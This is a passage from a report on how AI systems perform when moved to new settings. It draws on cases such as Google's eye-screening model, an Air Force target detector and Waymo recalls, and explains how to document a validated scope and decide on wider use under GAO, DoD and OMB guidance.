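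Google's model had already passed a test on stored photographs from Thailand. In that 2019 study, listed in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), it had a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 95.6% for moderate or worse disease. The validation covered images from many models of camera, but it did not cover a nurse using the model in a busy clinic while the patient waited.

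In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed nurses at work in 11 Thai clinics and interviewed them. The visits took place over eight months, alongside a separate study of the model's accuracy (Beede 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The researchers found that lighting varied between clinics and affected the quality of the photographs. The model rejected images below a set standard as "ungradable", including some in which a nurse saw no sign of disease.

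MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Under the original protocol, patients whose images were rejected had to visit a specialist on another day, often missing a day's work. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted. The clinics also had to upload every image to Google's servers, and slow internet connections made the queues longer. One nurse said patients had waited since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten people in its first two hours.

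These problems did not show up as wrong answers, because a model that rejects poor photographs keeps its error rate low on the ones it reads. If it rejects 20 of every 100 patients' photographs and the clinic refers all 20 patients, the specialists have more work whether or not those patients are ill. An accuracy figure for the other 80 doesn't include that extra work.

During the fieldwork, Google's researchers changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images together with the patient's records and decided whether a referral was necessary. Google did not change the image quality standard.

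The accuracy study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), analysed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the model had a sensitivity of 91.4%, against 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked every image. Specificity was about 95% for both. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, including people with unreadable images or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease.

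The trial started in December 2018 and overlapped with the fieldwork, so its results can't show whether the new protocol fixed the problem Google found. The trial also excluded patients whose eyes the nurses could not photograph. It does show that the model kept most of its accuracy when it moved into clinics, and that the difficulty was in fitting the clinics' work around it.

### A wider rollout that held up in India

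The same model did well on a much larger scale in India. Aravind Eye Hospitals, Google and its sister company Verily used it to screen more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. Researchers drew a random sample of images roughly once a quarter from 2019 to 2023, and three US ophthalmologists graded each image without relying on the model's answer. Brant and colleagues report results for 4,537 patients from 45 sites, and 38% of the patients were from rural sites.

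For severe or proliferative disease, the most advanced stages, the model's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. It graded four such patients as moderate, but the clinics also referred moderate cases, so none of the four missed a referral. Only about half of the patients it graded as severe or worse had disease that advanced, which is unsurprising when fewer than 4% of all patients do.

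The photographs were almost as hard to read as in Thailand. The model rejected 20.9% of them, while the ophthalmologists considered only 13.1% unreadable. It rejected almost a third of the photographs from people over 60. But the clinics prepared for bad photographs differently. Staff took up to three pictures of each eye, and if none was good enough, they used drops to widen the pupils and tried again.

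Several other things probably helped. Google had included images from Indian hospitals in the development data, and many of the sites had an ophthalmologist on hand or available by video. The referral rule left a margin, so a grade one step too low rarely changed what happened to the patient. The regular samples would also have given the partners a chance to notice a decline. No one has tested which of these mattered most.

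The result deserves some caution. Brant and colleagues counted only images on which all three graders agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest. The researchers included Google and Verily staff, and the patients came from one state.

An older study of another tool shows that India could be a difficult place to use one. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a commercial model built on hospital photographs of eyes with widened pupils. Field workers went from house to house in 20 regions of India and photographed 20,489 eyes of 11,199 people, using handheld cameras and no drops to widen the pupils. The model correctly identified only 63% of the eyes that needed a referral, and 30% of the eyes it marked for referral needed one. The camera, the operators and the surroundings had all changed at once, so the study can't show which change caused the errors.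 The results do suggest that Aravind's extra photographs and eye drops were a sensible expense.

An AI tool that does well in testing can do worse with new users. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes chatbots that identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory. Volunteers who asked them for help with a medical problem got worse results than with a Google search because of how they asked their questions. A newer chatbot might do better by asking for missing details, but researchers would have to test it with ordinary people to find out.

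### A missile detector and a new camera angle

In a talk, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental Air Force program for recognising targets. Defense One reported the talk in December 2021, in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program worked well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down on several missiles, and Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

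The program's confidence didn't reflect this. According to Simpson, it was 90%. If that figure had been reliable, about 90 of every 100 identifications would have been correct. An analyst who trusted it would have accepted dozens of false identifications in every 100. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the program, and didn't think the Air Force should give up on this kind of AI.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the public account doesn't show that a small change of angle can ruin a system, although people often cite the case as proof of this. The account doesn't include the number of test images, a definition of "accurate", the program's name or what the Air Force did with it afterwards. It gives no score for the original conditions, only the statement that the program did well.

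Later retellings have made the case sound firmer than it was. In a 2026 article, Air Force Times wrote that the program scored about 25% "in real conditions", although Simpson had described a switch between two sets of sensor data. The same article repeats Pentagon figures, published by Bloomberg in 2024, for Maven, a platform that helps US forces find and select targets. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures fit the general pattern, but the article doesn't explain how they were measured, so a reader can't check whether the images differed in anything besides weather and visibility. The figures may also be out of date.

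Defense One also explains why such failures may be hard to prevent. A driverless-car company can send vehicles out to photograph pedestrians from every side. The Air Force can't do the same with Chinese or Russian missiles, so its developers often have many images from one viewpoint and few from any other. They can fill some of the gap with artificial images, but results on those may not carry over to real ones.

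### Robotaxis on freeways

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began its service on city streets and later added freeways. By May 2026 it was operating in ten major cities and providing more than half a million trips a week, according to the Miami Herald. Developers list the conditions an automated vehicle should handle, such as road types, speeds and weather, in its operational design domain. Adding freeways formally expands that domain, but the single entry "freeways" covers many situations, including some that seldom occur on city streets.

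In June 2026 Waymo recalled its vehicles because, in some circumstances, they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo told the US road safety regulator that the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo kept this description when it updated the filing in July. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars had driven past signs announcing that a ramp was closed.

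Better recognition of cones and signs would not be enough to address the second cause if the car detected the closure and still rated the closed lane as safer. A test that checked only whether the car detected construction zones could have missed this problem.

A similar problem led to another recall five months later. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department cited three cars that had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another that had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. Days later Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs the traffic. The company said it knew of no collisions or injuries connected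 with the closed lanes and was still working on a remedy.

Reports differ on how many cars the November recalls covered. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives 4,488, the whole driverless fleet, while The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871. By either count, a fault in one version of the software affected thousands of cars at once.

Speed also mattered in an earlier recall. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car slowed down at a flooded stretch of a San Antonio road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour, but drove into the water and was swept away (The Washington Times, 2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the defect occurs on "higher speed roadways", where a car may detect a flooded lane and slow without stopping. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and had sent all of them an interim remedy by the time it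 filed the report in May.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus but moved off again before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or folded in its stop sign. Any city with school buses could have exposed that fault, and a larger fleet encounters more school buses, so the recall is not evidence about the service's growth.

### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

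The cases involve different kinds of expansion, and most involve more than one.

| Case | What expanded or changed | How people found out |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis model | Hospital and patient population, along with the definition of sepsis | Hospital researchers compared scores with later diagnoses. |
| Google's eye model in Thailand | Operating environment and workflow | Researchers watched nurses use it. |
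| Google's eye model in India | Number and variety of sites, and scale | Ophthalmologists graded regular random samples. |
| Handheld eye screening in India | Camera, operators and surroundings | Researchers ran a field study. |
| Medical chatbots | Users | Researchers tested them with volunteers. |
| Air Force missile detector | Sensor, viewing angle and number of targets | Testers tried a second set of data. |
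| Waymo | Road type and scale | Cars made mistakes on public roads. |

More of these moves went badly than well, but that doesn't mean that most moves go badly. Researchers, journalists and companies choose which cases to make public. Let $f$ be the share of all moves that fail, $a$ the chance that a failure becomes public and $b$ the chance that a success does. The share of failures among public cases is then

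$$\frac{f\,a}{f\,a + (1-f)\,b}.$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 moves to new settings fail, and that 30% of failures but only 3% of successes become public. Readers will hear of 30 failures and 27 successes, and may conclude that about half of all moves fail when the true figure is 10%. Selective reporting can also make failures seem too rare. If 500 of the 1,000 moves fail, but companies keep nearly all of their failures quiet and only 3% become public, compared with 30% of successes, readers will hear of 15 failures and 150 successes. They will put the failure rate at about 9% when it is 50%.

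Published cases could overstate or understate how often systems fail in new settings. A surprising failure at a well-known company makes a good news story or research paper, while a hospital that finds its tool works as expected has little reason to publish anything. But a hospital that never tests its tool can't report a failure, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis models without checking them locally. The four health systems in their study had staff who could run such a check. Smaller hospitals may have had better or worse results without knowing it.

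Records that companies must file with a regulator are less selective, but they don't show how often the system had an opportunity to fail. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a count of crashes or other incidents can't give a rate without that number. For Waymo's construction-zone recall, it would be the number of times its cars came to a closed freeway lane. The number of trips or miles is a poor substitute, because a fleet that moves from quiet streets to busy freeways can drive twice as far and meet ten times as many closures.

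Lin and colleagues cite a better analysis, which compared crashes over 7.14 million driverless Waymo miles with a benchmark for human drivers, but its findings apply only to the kinds of places and roads it matched. Severe crashes are so rare that showing a difference in their rate can take hundreds of millions of miles. The company that runs the cars usually has the best data on those miles, and it also has an interest in the result.

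Hospitals could produce better estimates fairly easily by sampling their own cases, as Aravind did, but so far few have published the results. Brant and colleagues believe theirs was the first large report on how an approved eye-disease AI performed after it went into use. It appeared seven years after US regulators cleared the first such device.

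## Writing down what was validated

Epic's original performance figure for its sepsis model depended on how the company defined sepsis and when it judged the illness to have begun. A hospital that had only the figure couldn't tell whether it applied to its wards. A scope record is a short document that describes a system's validated scope and keeps such details next to the results. It is precise enough if two people who took no part in the testing can read it and agree on whether a proposed use falls within that scope.

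### What belongs in the record

The record should start with the task and the decision that depends on it, because an error rate that suits one decision may be wrong for another. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary detector of chemical attacks. If its developers reward it only for catching attacks, it will raise more false alarms, possibly so many that troops can't use it. Wrongly flagging 5% of intact buildings as damaged may be fine when each mistake takes up half an hour of an inspector's time, but not when an insurer pays out on every flag.

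The entries on population, inputs, equipment and surroundings should describe the cases that testers actually used, with numbers where possible. For example, "sun at least 25 degrees above the horizon" is better than "daylight", which leaves the reader to guess about dusk. Equipment needs its own entry because it can matter unexpectedly. The hip-fracture model's apparent skill, for instance, depended partly on the scanner. For surroundings, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) has a useful checklist that includes cloud cover, sun angle, vegetation, snow and passing vehicles. Indoor tools need different entries, such as internet speed, since slow connections lengthened the queues in the Thai clinics that used Google's system.

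The record should also cover how the system's users were trained, how much output each of them reviews, and what share of errors they catch. GAO suggests that auditors collect assessments of how the work is divided between people and the AI system. The version entry should include settings as well as the model's version number. If someone lowers the score at which the damage tool flags a building, its rates of false alarms and missed damage both change, even though the model is the same.

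Results for subgroups are most useful with case counts, since "65%" could be based on 20 cases or 2,000. A list of known failures helps users watch for them. Excluded uses are ones the agency has decided against, so they need an entry separate from untested conditions, which only lack evidence. The agency might allow use in an untested condition after a test, but it may want to keep an exclusion whatever a test shows.

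### A record for the damage tool

The table below shows what the hypothetical emergency agency might write. It also includes the minimum result the agency needs, because without it nobody could judge whether a weaker result in a new town is good enough.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Mark each building in an aerial photograph as damaged or intact. |
| Decision supported | Which buildings inspectors visit in the first week after a storm |
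| Population | Buildings of up to three storeys in one region's coastal towns, after storms. Test set: 2,000 buildings in four towns, 400 of them damaged (12% to 31% per town) |
| Inputs and equipment | Colour photographs from camera A, 10 cm per pixel, taken from 600 to 900 metres |
| Surroundings | Sun at least 25 degrees above the horizon, no snow or standing water, one to four days after the storm |
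| Users and training | Agency analysts with a two-day course; six took part in the test |
| Human review | An analyst checks every flag before a visit, with at most 300 flags per analyst per day. In the test, analysts rejected 72 of 80 false flags and 9 of 360 correct ones. |
| Version | Model 2.3, flag threshold 0.5, map of building outlines from March 2026 |
| Minimum result | Finds at least 85% of damaged buildings and flags at most 8% of intact ones |
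| Overall result | Found 360 of 400 damaged buildings (90%); flagged 80 of 1,600 intact ones (5%) |
| Damaged buildings found, by neighbours | At least one damaged neighbour: 330 of 350 (94%). No damaged neighbour: 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Damaged buildings found, by roof | Shingle: 279 of 300 (93%). Metal: 68 of 80 (85%). Flat: 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Known failures | Flags blue tarpaulins and deep shadows; misses damage under an intact roof |
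| Excluded uses | Visits without an analyst's check, repair estimates, decisions on insurance claims |
| Not tested | Night, snow, floods, wildfires, earthquakes, other cameras, taller buildings, other regions |

The entry on human review shows that the agency's results differ from the tool's. The tool found 360 of the 400 damaged buildings, or 90%, but analysts wrongly rejected 9 of those flags, so inspectors would have visited 351, or 88%. The review would also have reduced wasted visits from 80 to 8. A manager who tells the mayor that "the system finds 90%" is leaving out the effect of the analysts' review.

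### Three proposed uses

Suppose a storm hits a fifth town on the same coast. The usual aircraft photographs it at noon two days later, most roofs are shingle, and each analyst expects about 150 flags. This use is inside the scope. The test did not include this town, but the agency had defined the population as the region's coastal towns, and that definition has some support because the four tested towns had quite different amounts of damage.

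Flying over the same town at night is outside the validated conditions, because all the photographs in the test were taken in sunlight. Everything else still matches the record.

A third proposal is harder to place. The region's main port has the right climate, camera and analysts, but about 40% of the buildings likely to suffer damage there have flat roofs. The test included flat roofs, so they are not an untested condition. Across the other two roof types the tool found 347 of 380 damaged buildings, or 91.3%. If those rates hold, the share it would find in the port is

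$$0.60 \times 0.913 + 0.40 \times 0.65 \approx 0.81.$$

That is below the 85% minimum. However, the 65% figure for flat roofs comes from only 13 out of 20 buildings, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 82%. Using those two values in place of 65%, the result for the port could be from 72% to 88%, so the agency can't tell whether the tool would meet its minimum there. If the agency checked the tool on another hundred damaged flat roofs and the rate stayed near 65%, the range for the port would shrink to about 7 percentage points, and the agency could conclude that the tool would not meet the minimum.

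If the record had given only the overall 90%, readers would have judged the port to be well within the validated conditions. They would have ruled it out too confidently if the record had given the 65% for flat roofs without the counts.

### Existing documents that cover part of the scope

Most organisations could take some of this information from documents that developers already produce. One is the operational design domain, the list of conditions a system is designed for, such as the one Waymo expanded when it added freeways. For the damage tool, it would supply most of the entries on inputs and surroundings, but it would usually leave out the decision, the reviewers' workload and the measured error rates. A developer can also list "light rain" because the system was designed for it, without having tested the system in rain.

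The Department of Defense guidebook on AI warns that machine-learning systems can also fail at scattered points in the middle of the permitted range, so even thorough testing at its edges may not be enough. Staying within the listed conditions makes good performance more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

A model card is a short document that comes with a trained model and describes its intended uses, test results in relevant conditions and known weaknesses. A data card does the same for a dataset. According to the guidebook, a good data card covers where the data came from, why and when it was collected, what the labels mean, and how developers cleaned, altered or added to the data. A data card for the damage tool might show that all the training photographs came from two summers, which would be a reason to test the tool on photographs taken in winter light.

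The development team writes both cards, often before anyone knows where the model will be used. The team can describe the photographs it used, but it can't know that a particular agency has six analysts or that its building map is two years old. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) treats data, models and systems as separate things to document. The cards cover the data and the model, but much of the validated scope concerns the system in use.

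DoD hasn't been entirely clear about whether its programmes need these cards. In Manual 5000.101, it requires every test strategy to include both, but in its data management rules it asks programme managers to develop them only "as necessary".

### What GAO asks agencies to document

GAO's 2021 framework comes closer to describing the whole system. Under practice 3.1, an agency should catalogue the system's model and non-model components, along with their operating specifications and parameters. The damage tool's non-model components include its photo-stitching software and the map of building outlines. If the map is out of date, the tool can't flag houses built since it was made, however good the model is. GAO wants auditors to ask how well each component suits the available data and the operating conditions.

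Practice 3.4 is to assess whether each component's outputs are appropriate for the operational context. For example, a correct flag is no use to an inspector if it lacks a street address. Auditors would check this by reviewing the outputs alongside the agency's rules for acting on them, and by interviewing the agency's lawyers and technical staff.

Under Practice 3.5, which applies to the system as a whole, the agency should document its assessment methods, performance metrics and outcomes, including limitations and any corrective actions. GAO also advises agencies to document their test plans for individual components in enough detail that outside assessors can reasonably reproduce the results.

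An agency could follow all three practices and still have no clear statement of which conditions its evidence covers. The framework addresses the other parts of that statement under separate practices: assumptions about the operating environment under 2.3, differences between populations under 3.8, human supervision under 3.9, and conditions for wider use under 4.5. This arrangement suits an auditor working through a checklist, but an official who has an hour to consider a new proposal needs the answers in one place.

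Writing the record may also help the people who write it. *AI System Documentation*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), argues that documentation makes developers reflect more on a system's effects. Someone who has to fill in "flat roofs: 13 of 20" for the damage tool will notice how small the sample was.

### What DoD requires of test data

A scope record is only as reliable as the test it describes, and DoD's rules for tests are more specific than GAO's. Manual 5000.101 distinguishes an ordinary test dataset from an independent one. Developers and testers share the ordinary set, which may come from the same population as the training data. The independent set must have no examples in common with the training, validation or ordinary test data, and testers must withhold it from developers. Otherwise, developers could keep adjusting the model until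 it passed, and the score would be weak evidence of how the model performs on new cases.

DoD also requires the independent set to represent realistic operations and to allow for faulty inputs. It must include out-of-distribution examples, which are cases unlike those in the training data, to show how well the system handles changing conditions. For the damage tool, testers might hold back photographs of a town the developers have never seen, some blurred frames, and images from a few flights in weak winter light. The manual provides for expanding the set over time to cover more of the conditions the system will operate in.

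Operational testers must define in advance what counts as an adequate test, and DoD suggests two kinds of measure. One compares the test data with the training data, so that testers don't mistake near copies of the training photographs for a demanding test. The other compares the test data with the operating environment, including whether features that occur together in use also occur together in the test. Both are necessary, because photographs of snow-covered villages would be very different from the training data but irrelevant to a system used on a tropical coast.

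DoD leaves the formulas and the pass marks to the testers. One simple version of the second measure would divide cases into combinations of features, such as "metal roof in direct sun". If $p(c)$ is the share of real cases that combination $c$ makes up, and $T$ is the set of combinations in the test data, then

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_{c \in T} p(c).$$

Suppose every metal roof among the agency's 2,000 test buildings was photographed under cloud. If metal roofs in direct sun make up 12% of the buildings the agency expects to photograph, coverage is at most 88%. Separate entries for roofs and light would hide this gap, because the test includes both metal roofs and direct sun, just never together. The gap matters because glare from sunlit metal could confuse the tool.

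The manual focuses on systems that learn from labelled examples and excludes generative AI until testing procedures mature. The department's list of manuals, now under the name DoW, lists no changes to it since December 2024.

The Department of Defense's nearest equivalent to a formal validated scope is accreditation, in which an official accepts a model or dataset for a specific intended use. The department's guidebook on AI suggests questions to ask before using a dataset beyond that use, such as whether performance would decline gradually or break down suddenly, and what further testing a new mission would need. When the guidebook came out in February 2025, the department had issued no official guidance on how to meet the accreditation requirement for data.

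### How records fail

Many records describe the validated use too broadly in the first line. If the agency had written that its tool "supports disaster response", wildfires, night flights and foreign coasts would all seem to be in scope. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems lists among the main difficulties requirements that are too broad, too narrow or impossible to test. It gives the example of a driverless vehicle designed for American roads with full pavement markings, which the military might later need in Britain or on unmarked roads. A record that said "drives on paved roads" would cover all three settings, and a planner who relied on it would not know that the vehicle had never driven on the left.

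A description can also be too narrow. If the agency defined the population as its four test towns, every other town would fall outside it and the tool would go unused after most storms. The guidebook treats this as a risk too, since commanders may fail to use a system in a new situation where it would have worked.

A precise record can still mislead if the test data came from the same pool as the training data. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI describes a common practice of setting aside 10% to 30% of the training dataset for testing. Developers may then split this portion to create an independent test set for outside testers, and the guidebook recommends checking that the portions are statistically similar. Such a set can satisfy two of the manual's rules, because it shares no examples with the training data and testers can keep it secret. But it is unlikely to contain the out-of-distribution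 examples that the manual also requires. The scope record should therefore include where the test cases came from as well as how many there were.

Sometimes the record has a gap because nobody measured the condition. The agency's table can specify photographs taken one to four days after a storm only because someone kept the flight dates. Without them, the agency might use the tool in the third week, when owners have covered their roofs with blue tarpaulins that the tool wrongly labels as holes. NIST recommends that organisations document which of the risks they have identified will go unmeasured, and why. An entry such as "Not tested: night flights, because the aircraft had no suitable camera" is more useful to a later reader than a blank, which could mean that nobody thought of night flights.

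Finally, even a good record is useless if only the procurement office sees it. The analyst on duty when night photographs arrive needs to know that they are outside the validated scope. DoD requires operational testers to evaluate, among other things, the instructions users receive and how well users can predict a system's actions outside its expected range. An agency could run a similar, inexpensive test by giving a few analysts the record and a dozen proposed uses, then checking whether they correctly identify which uses are within scope.

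Software can do part of this job. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI describes runtime assurance, in which a monitoring program checks each input and switches to a simpler, more dependable method when the main model can't handle that input reliably. A photograph file usually contains the time, place and camera, so the damage tool could automatically send pictures from night flights or unfamiliar cameras straight to an analyst. The tool would have more trouble checking entries that the file doesn't contain, such as the analyst's training or what the agency plans to do with the flags.

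### Whether an incomplete list is worth having

A sceptic could object that writing down conditions is futile because no list can be complete. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems gives this objection some support, estimating that weather, terrain, clutter, adversaries and teammates can easily combine into billions or trillions of situations. Thirty yes-or-no conditions already produce about a billion combinations, and forty produce about a trillion. The condition that causes the next failure may also be one that nobody has thought to list. A long, careful record could then do harm by persuading staff that a use is safe because it matches every entry.

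This is a good reason not to treat the record as a guarantee, but the record is still useful. Without it, the agency would have to rely on people's memories to know that it had never tried the tool at night, whereas anyone can check a written record before the aircraft takes off. The agency can also improve the list. After finding that its test had no sunlit metal roofs, it can add them to the untested conditions and collect photographs of them after the next storm.

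The objection does show that the record is more useful for ruling out uses than for approving them. When a proposed use conflicts with an entry, as the night flight does, the agency has a definite reason to test first. If the use matches every entry, as in the fifth town, the agency knows only that it resembles the test in the ways someone thought to write down. That is a reasonable basis for using the tool there, provided analysts still check the flags and inspectors visit some unflagged buildings.

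## Deciding whether a system may be used more widely

A scope record can show the damage agency that night flights are outside the tool's validated conditions, but the agency still has to decide whether to allow them, test the tool at night first, or rule them out. The last two practices in GAO's 2021 framework cover this decision.

### GAO's practices on expansion

In Practice 4.5, GAO asks agencies to identify the conditions, "if any", under which they may scale a system up or expand it beyond its current use. GAO wants them to do this before the expansion, even if the system has already proved useful. The words "if any" mean that an agency may conclude that no wider use is acceptable. The practice covers extending the same use, such as to additional regions, as well as using the system in a different operational setting.

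GAO's example is from its 2020 report on AI in medical services. Developers often design an AI tool to solve a problem at one health care system, based on that system's patients. Other institutions have different patients and procedures, so the tool may be biased or less accurate there. The tool must also be able to accept data from each new site, which gets harder as the number of sites grows. A hospital could solve the data problem but overlook the risk of bias or lower accuracy, because a working data connection shows only that the tool can read the hospital's records.

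Practice 4.4 is to assess whether a system is still useful where it already operates. One expert told GAO that a system trained on 2019 traffic patterns might not have been useful in 2020, when the pandemic reduced traffic. GAO advises agencies to consider whether they still need the system, how it compares with the alternatives, and what results would lead them to retire it. It makes sense to answer these questions before expanding a system, since it will be harder to give up once more staff depend on it.

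For practice 4.5, GAO suggests asking which assessments the agency has completed to find out whether the system can handle other problems, whether they identified conditions under which such uses can or can't go ahead, and how the agency used them in its decision. Auditors would collect monitoring results, internal and outside evaluations, audits by the agency's inspector general, and correspondence about the limits on scaling up. They would then interview developers, engineers, data scientists and programme managers about whether the conditions are appropriate. The correspondence could be especially useful because it may contain the only record of a gap in testing, such as an email in which a developer mentions that the team never tried the system in the dark.

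GAO doesn't arrange these questions into steps or name a decision-maker. For the night flights, an agency could use them in this order:

1. The manager who wants the flights writes a short proposal. It gives the expected benefit, which is a damage map by dawn, and every difference from the scope record.
2. The team that runs the tool shows, with recent monitoring results, that it still works well enough by day.
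3. A reviewer who doesn't report to the manager collects the existing evidence, then asks the developer and the analysts what they expect to go wrong.
4. The reviewer drafts conditions for the new use, including when the agency should not use the tool. One might be "not in towns without street lighting", which could rule out most towns after a bad storm.
5. The official responsible for the inspections makes the decision and signs it.
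6. The agency records the decision, the evidence, the conditions, an expiry date and the name of the person who can stop the flights. It adds night photographs to the validated scope only after a successful test.

The last name in the record matters because projects tend to continue by default. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reports that GAO staff gave similar advice, saying that someone must be responsible for stopping a model that is no longer appropriate.

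### How GAO made the framework and what it leaves out

GAO held a two-day forum in September 2020 with 23 experts from 20 organisations. It also conducted 34 interviews and reviewed 68 publications. GAO included a practice in the framework only if two or more sources had independently identified it as important. It then sent the draft to the forum's participants for comment.

This method shows that informed people agreed on the practices, but not that agencies following practice 4.5 have fewer failures. Some of the draft's reviewers had also supplied its ideas. The literature search ended in summer 2020, more than two years before generative AI tools were widely used by the public.

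GAO set no acceptable level of performance because the right level depends on the use. That is reasonable, but an agency could then satisfy practice 4.5 on paper with a condition such as "only where accuracy is adequate". The damage agency avoids this problem because its scope record already requires the tool to find at least 85% of damaged buildings and flag at most 8% of intact ones.

The framework is also voluntary. *Veterans Affairs* (Harris, 2025), GAO's testimony to Congress about that department, says only that agencies "can use" it. But GAO wrote the framework partly for auditors, so an agency that ignores it may still have to answer auditors' questions from it later.

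### The binding rules for civilian agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the White House, sets rules that those agencies must follow. The main ones are in its 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its risk practices. It doesn't cover state and local governments either, so it would apply to the damage agency only if that agency were federal.

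The risk practices apply to "high-impact" AI, which OMB defines as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, health, safety or access to government services. The damage tool would probably qualify, because its flags largely determine which damaged homes inspectors reach first. The analysts' check wouldn't necessarily change this, since AI can be high-impact under OMB's definition with or without human oversight.

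Before a high-impact use begins, the agency must test the system in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If it has no access to the model, it must use other methods, such as sending the vendor test data and obtaining the results. It must also complete an impact assessment, which covers the system's purpose, the suitability of its data and its benefits compared with the existing process. A reviewer inside the agency who didn't help develop the system must look for gaps, and the person who accepts the risk must sign. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system in a way that can detect changes in the context of use. If a high-impact use doesn't comply with the rules, the agency must safely discontinue it.

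OMB comes closest to describing expanded use in its definition of a "significant modification". This is an update to an AI application, or to the conditions or context of its use, that meaningfully alters its impact, "rendering prior evaluations, training, or documentation misleading". The definition explicitly includes significant changes to the context, scope or intended purpose. Flying the damage tool at night could therefore be a significant modification even if the software stayed the same.

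The reassessment requirement is weaker than the definition. Each impact assessment must include the agency's own requirements for reassessment after significant modifications "to an underlying AI system". A manager could read those words as covering only changes to the software, despite the broader definition. OMB also doesn't say the agency must finish the reassessment before the wider use begins.

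Treating the expansion as a new use case gives firmer protection, because OMB requires an impact assessment before any high-impact use case goes into service. But OMB doesn't explain when an expansion becomes a new use case. The damage agency could describe night flights as a new use or as an extension of the existing one, and its choice would affect how much work it had to do before the flights began.

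Other parts of the memorandum encourage faster approval. OMB asks agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks, and requires them to reuse resources such as assessments of AI performance. Reuse can save a second agency months of work, but that agency should ask for the test cases and methods as well as the score, so it can compare them with its own conditions.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must put the reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid. The officer must also reassess the waiver if the conditions or context of use change significantly, which is a clearer rule on changed context than the one for systems without a waiver.

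Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Where possible, people who interact with the AI must be able to opt in or out, and the agency must still follow the minimum practices where practicable. A pilot suits the night flights because the agency could photograph one town at night and again the next morning, then compare the results. But the pilot might never end. Taka Ariga, GAO's chief data scientist when it published the framework, told AFCEA that AI projects often begin as prototypes and move into broader use if they succeed. OMB doesn't define "limited", so the agency should set an end date and a maximum number of towns.

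OMB has since added rules on buying language models in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). This document still refers agencies to M-25-21, so it supplements the earlier memorandum.

### Choosing between refusal, limits, testing and repair

Decision-makers have options besides approving or refusing wider use. One participant in GAO's forum suggested that when tests can't provide enough confidence, an agency could rely less on the AI, supervise it more closely or re-engineer it so that it is easier to test. The table gives a fuller list.

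| Choice | What favours it | Example for the damage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Mistakes would do serious harm that nobody could catch or undo, or the existing method works as well. | An insurer wants to reject claims for every building without a flag. |
| Allow with limits | Mistakes are cheap or easy to catch, and delay is costly. | Night flags decide the order of visits, but inspectors still visit other buildings. |
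| Allow after local testing | The agency can test quickly compared with how long it will use the system. | A foreign agency compares the flags with its own inspectors' findings before adopting the tool. |
| Recalibrate | The system still ranks cases well, but its cutoff or risk estimates are wrong for the new setting. | Paler roofs abroad give damaged buildings lower scores. |
| Retrain | The system confuses cases that a person could tell apart from the same inputs, and labelled examples are available. | The tool misses visible damage on the port's flat roofs. |
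| Replace | The inputs lack the necessary information, or another system does better. | After an earthquake, roofs hide collapsed lower floors. |

Refusing a new use can also do harm. Suppose a storm damages 200 of a town's 1,000 buildings, and inspectors can visit 100 on the first day. If they choose at random, they will find about 20 damaged buildings. Suppose also that at night the tool flags only 60% of damaged buildings and 20% of intact ones, a performance far below the agency's minimum. It would flag 120 damaged buildings and 160 intact ones. Inspectors who visited 100 of these 280 buildings at random would find about 43 damaged ones, more than twice as many as without the tool.

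In general, flagged buildings are more likely to be damaged than the average building whenever

$$s > 1 - t,$$

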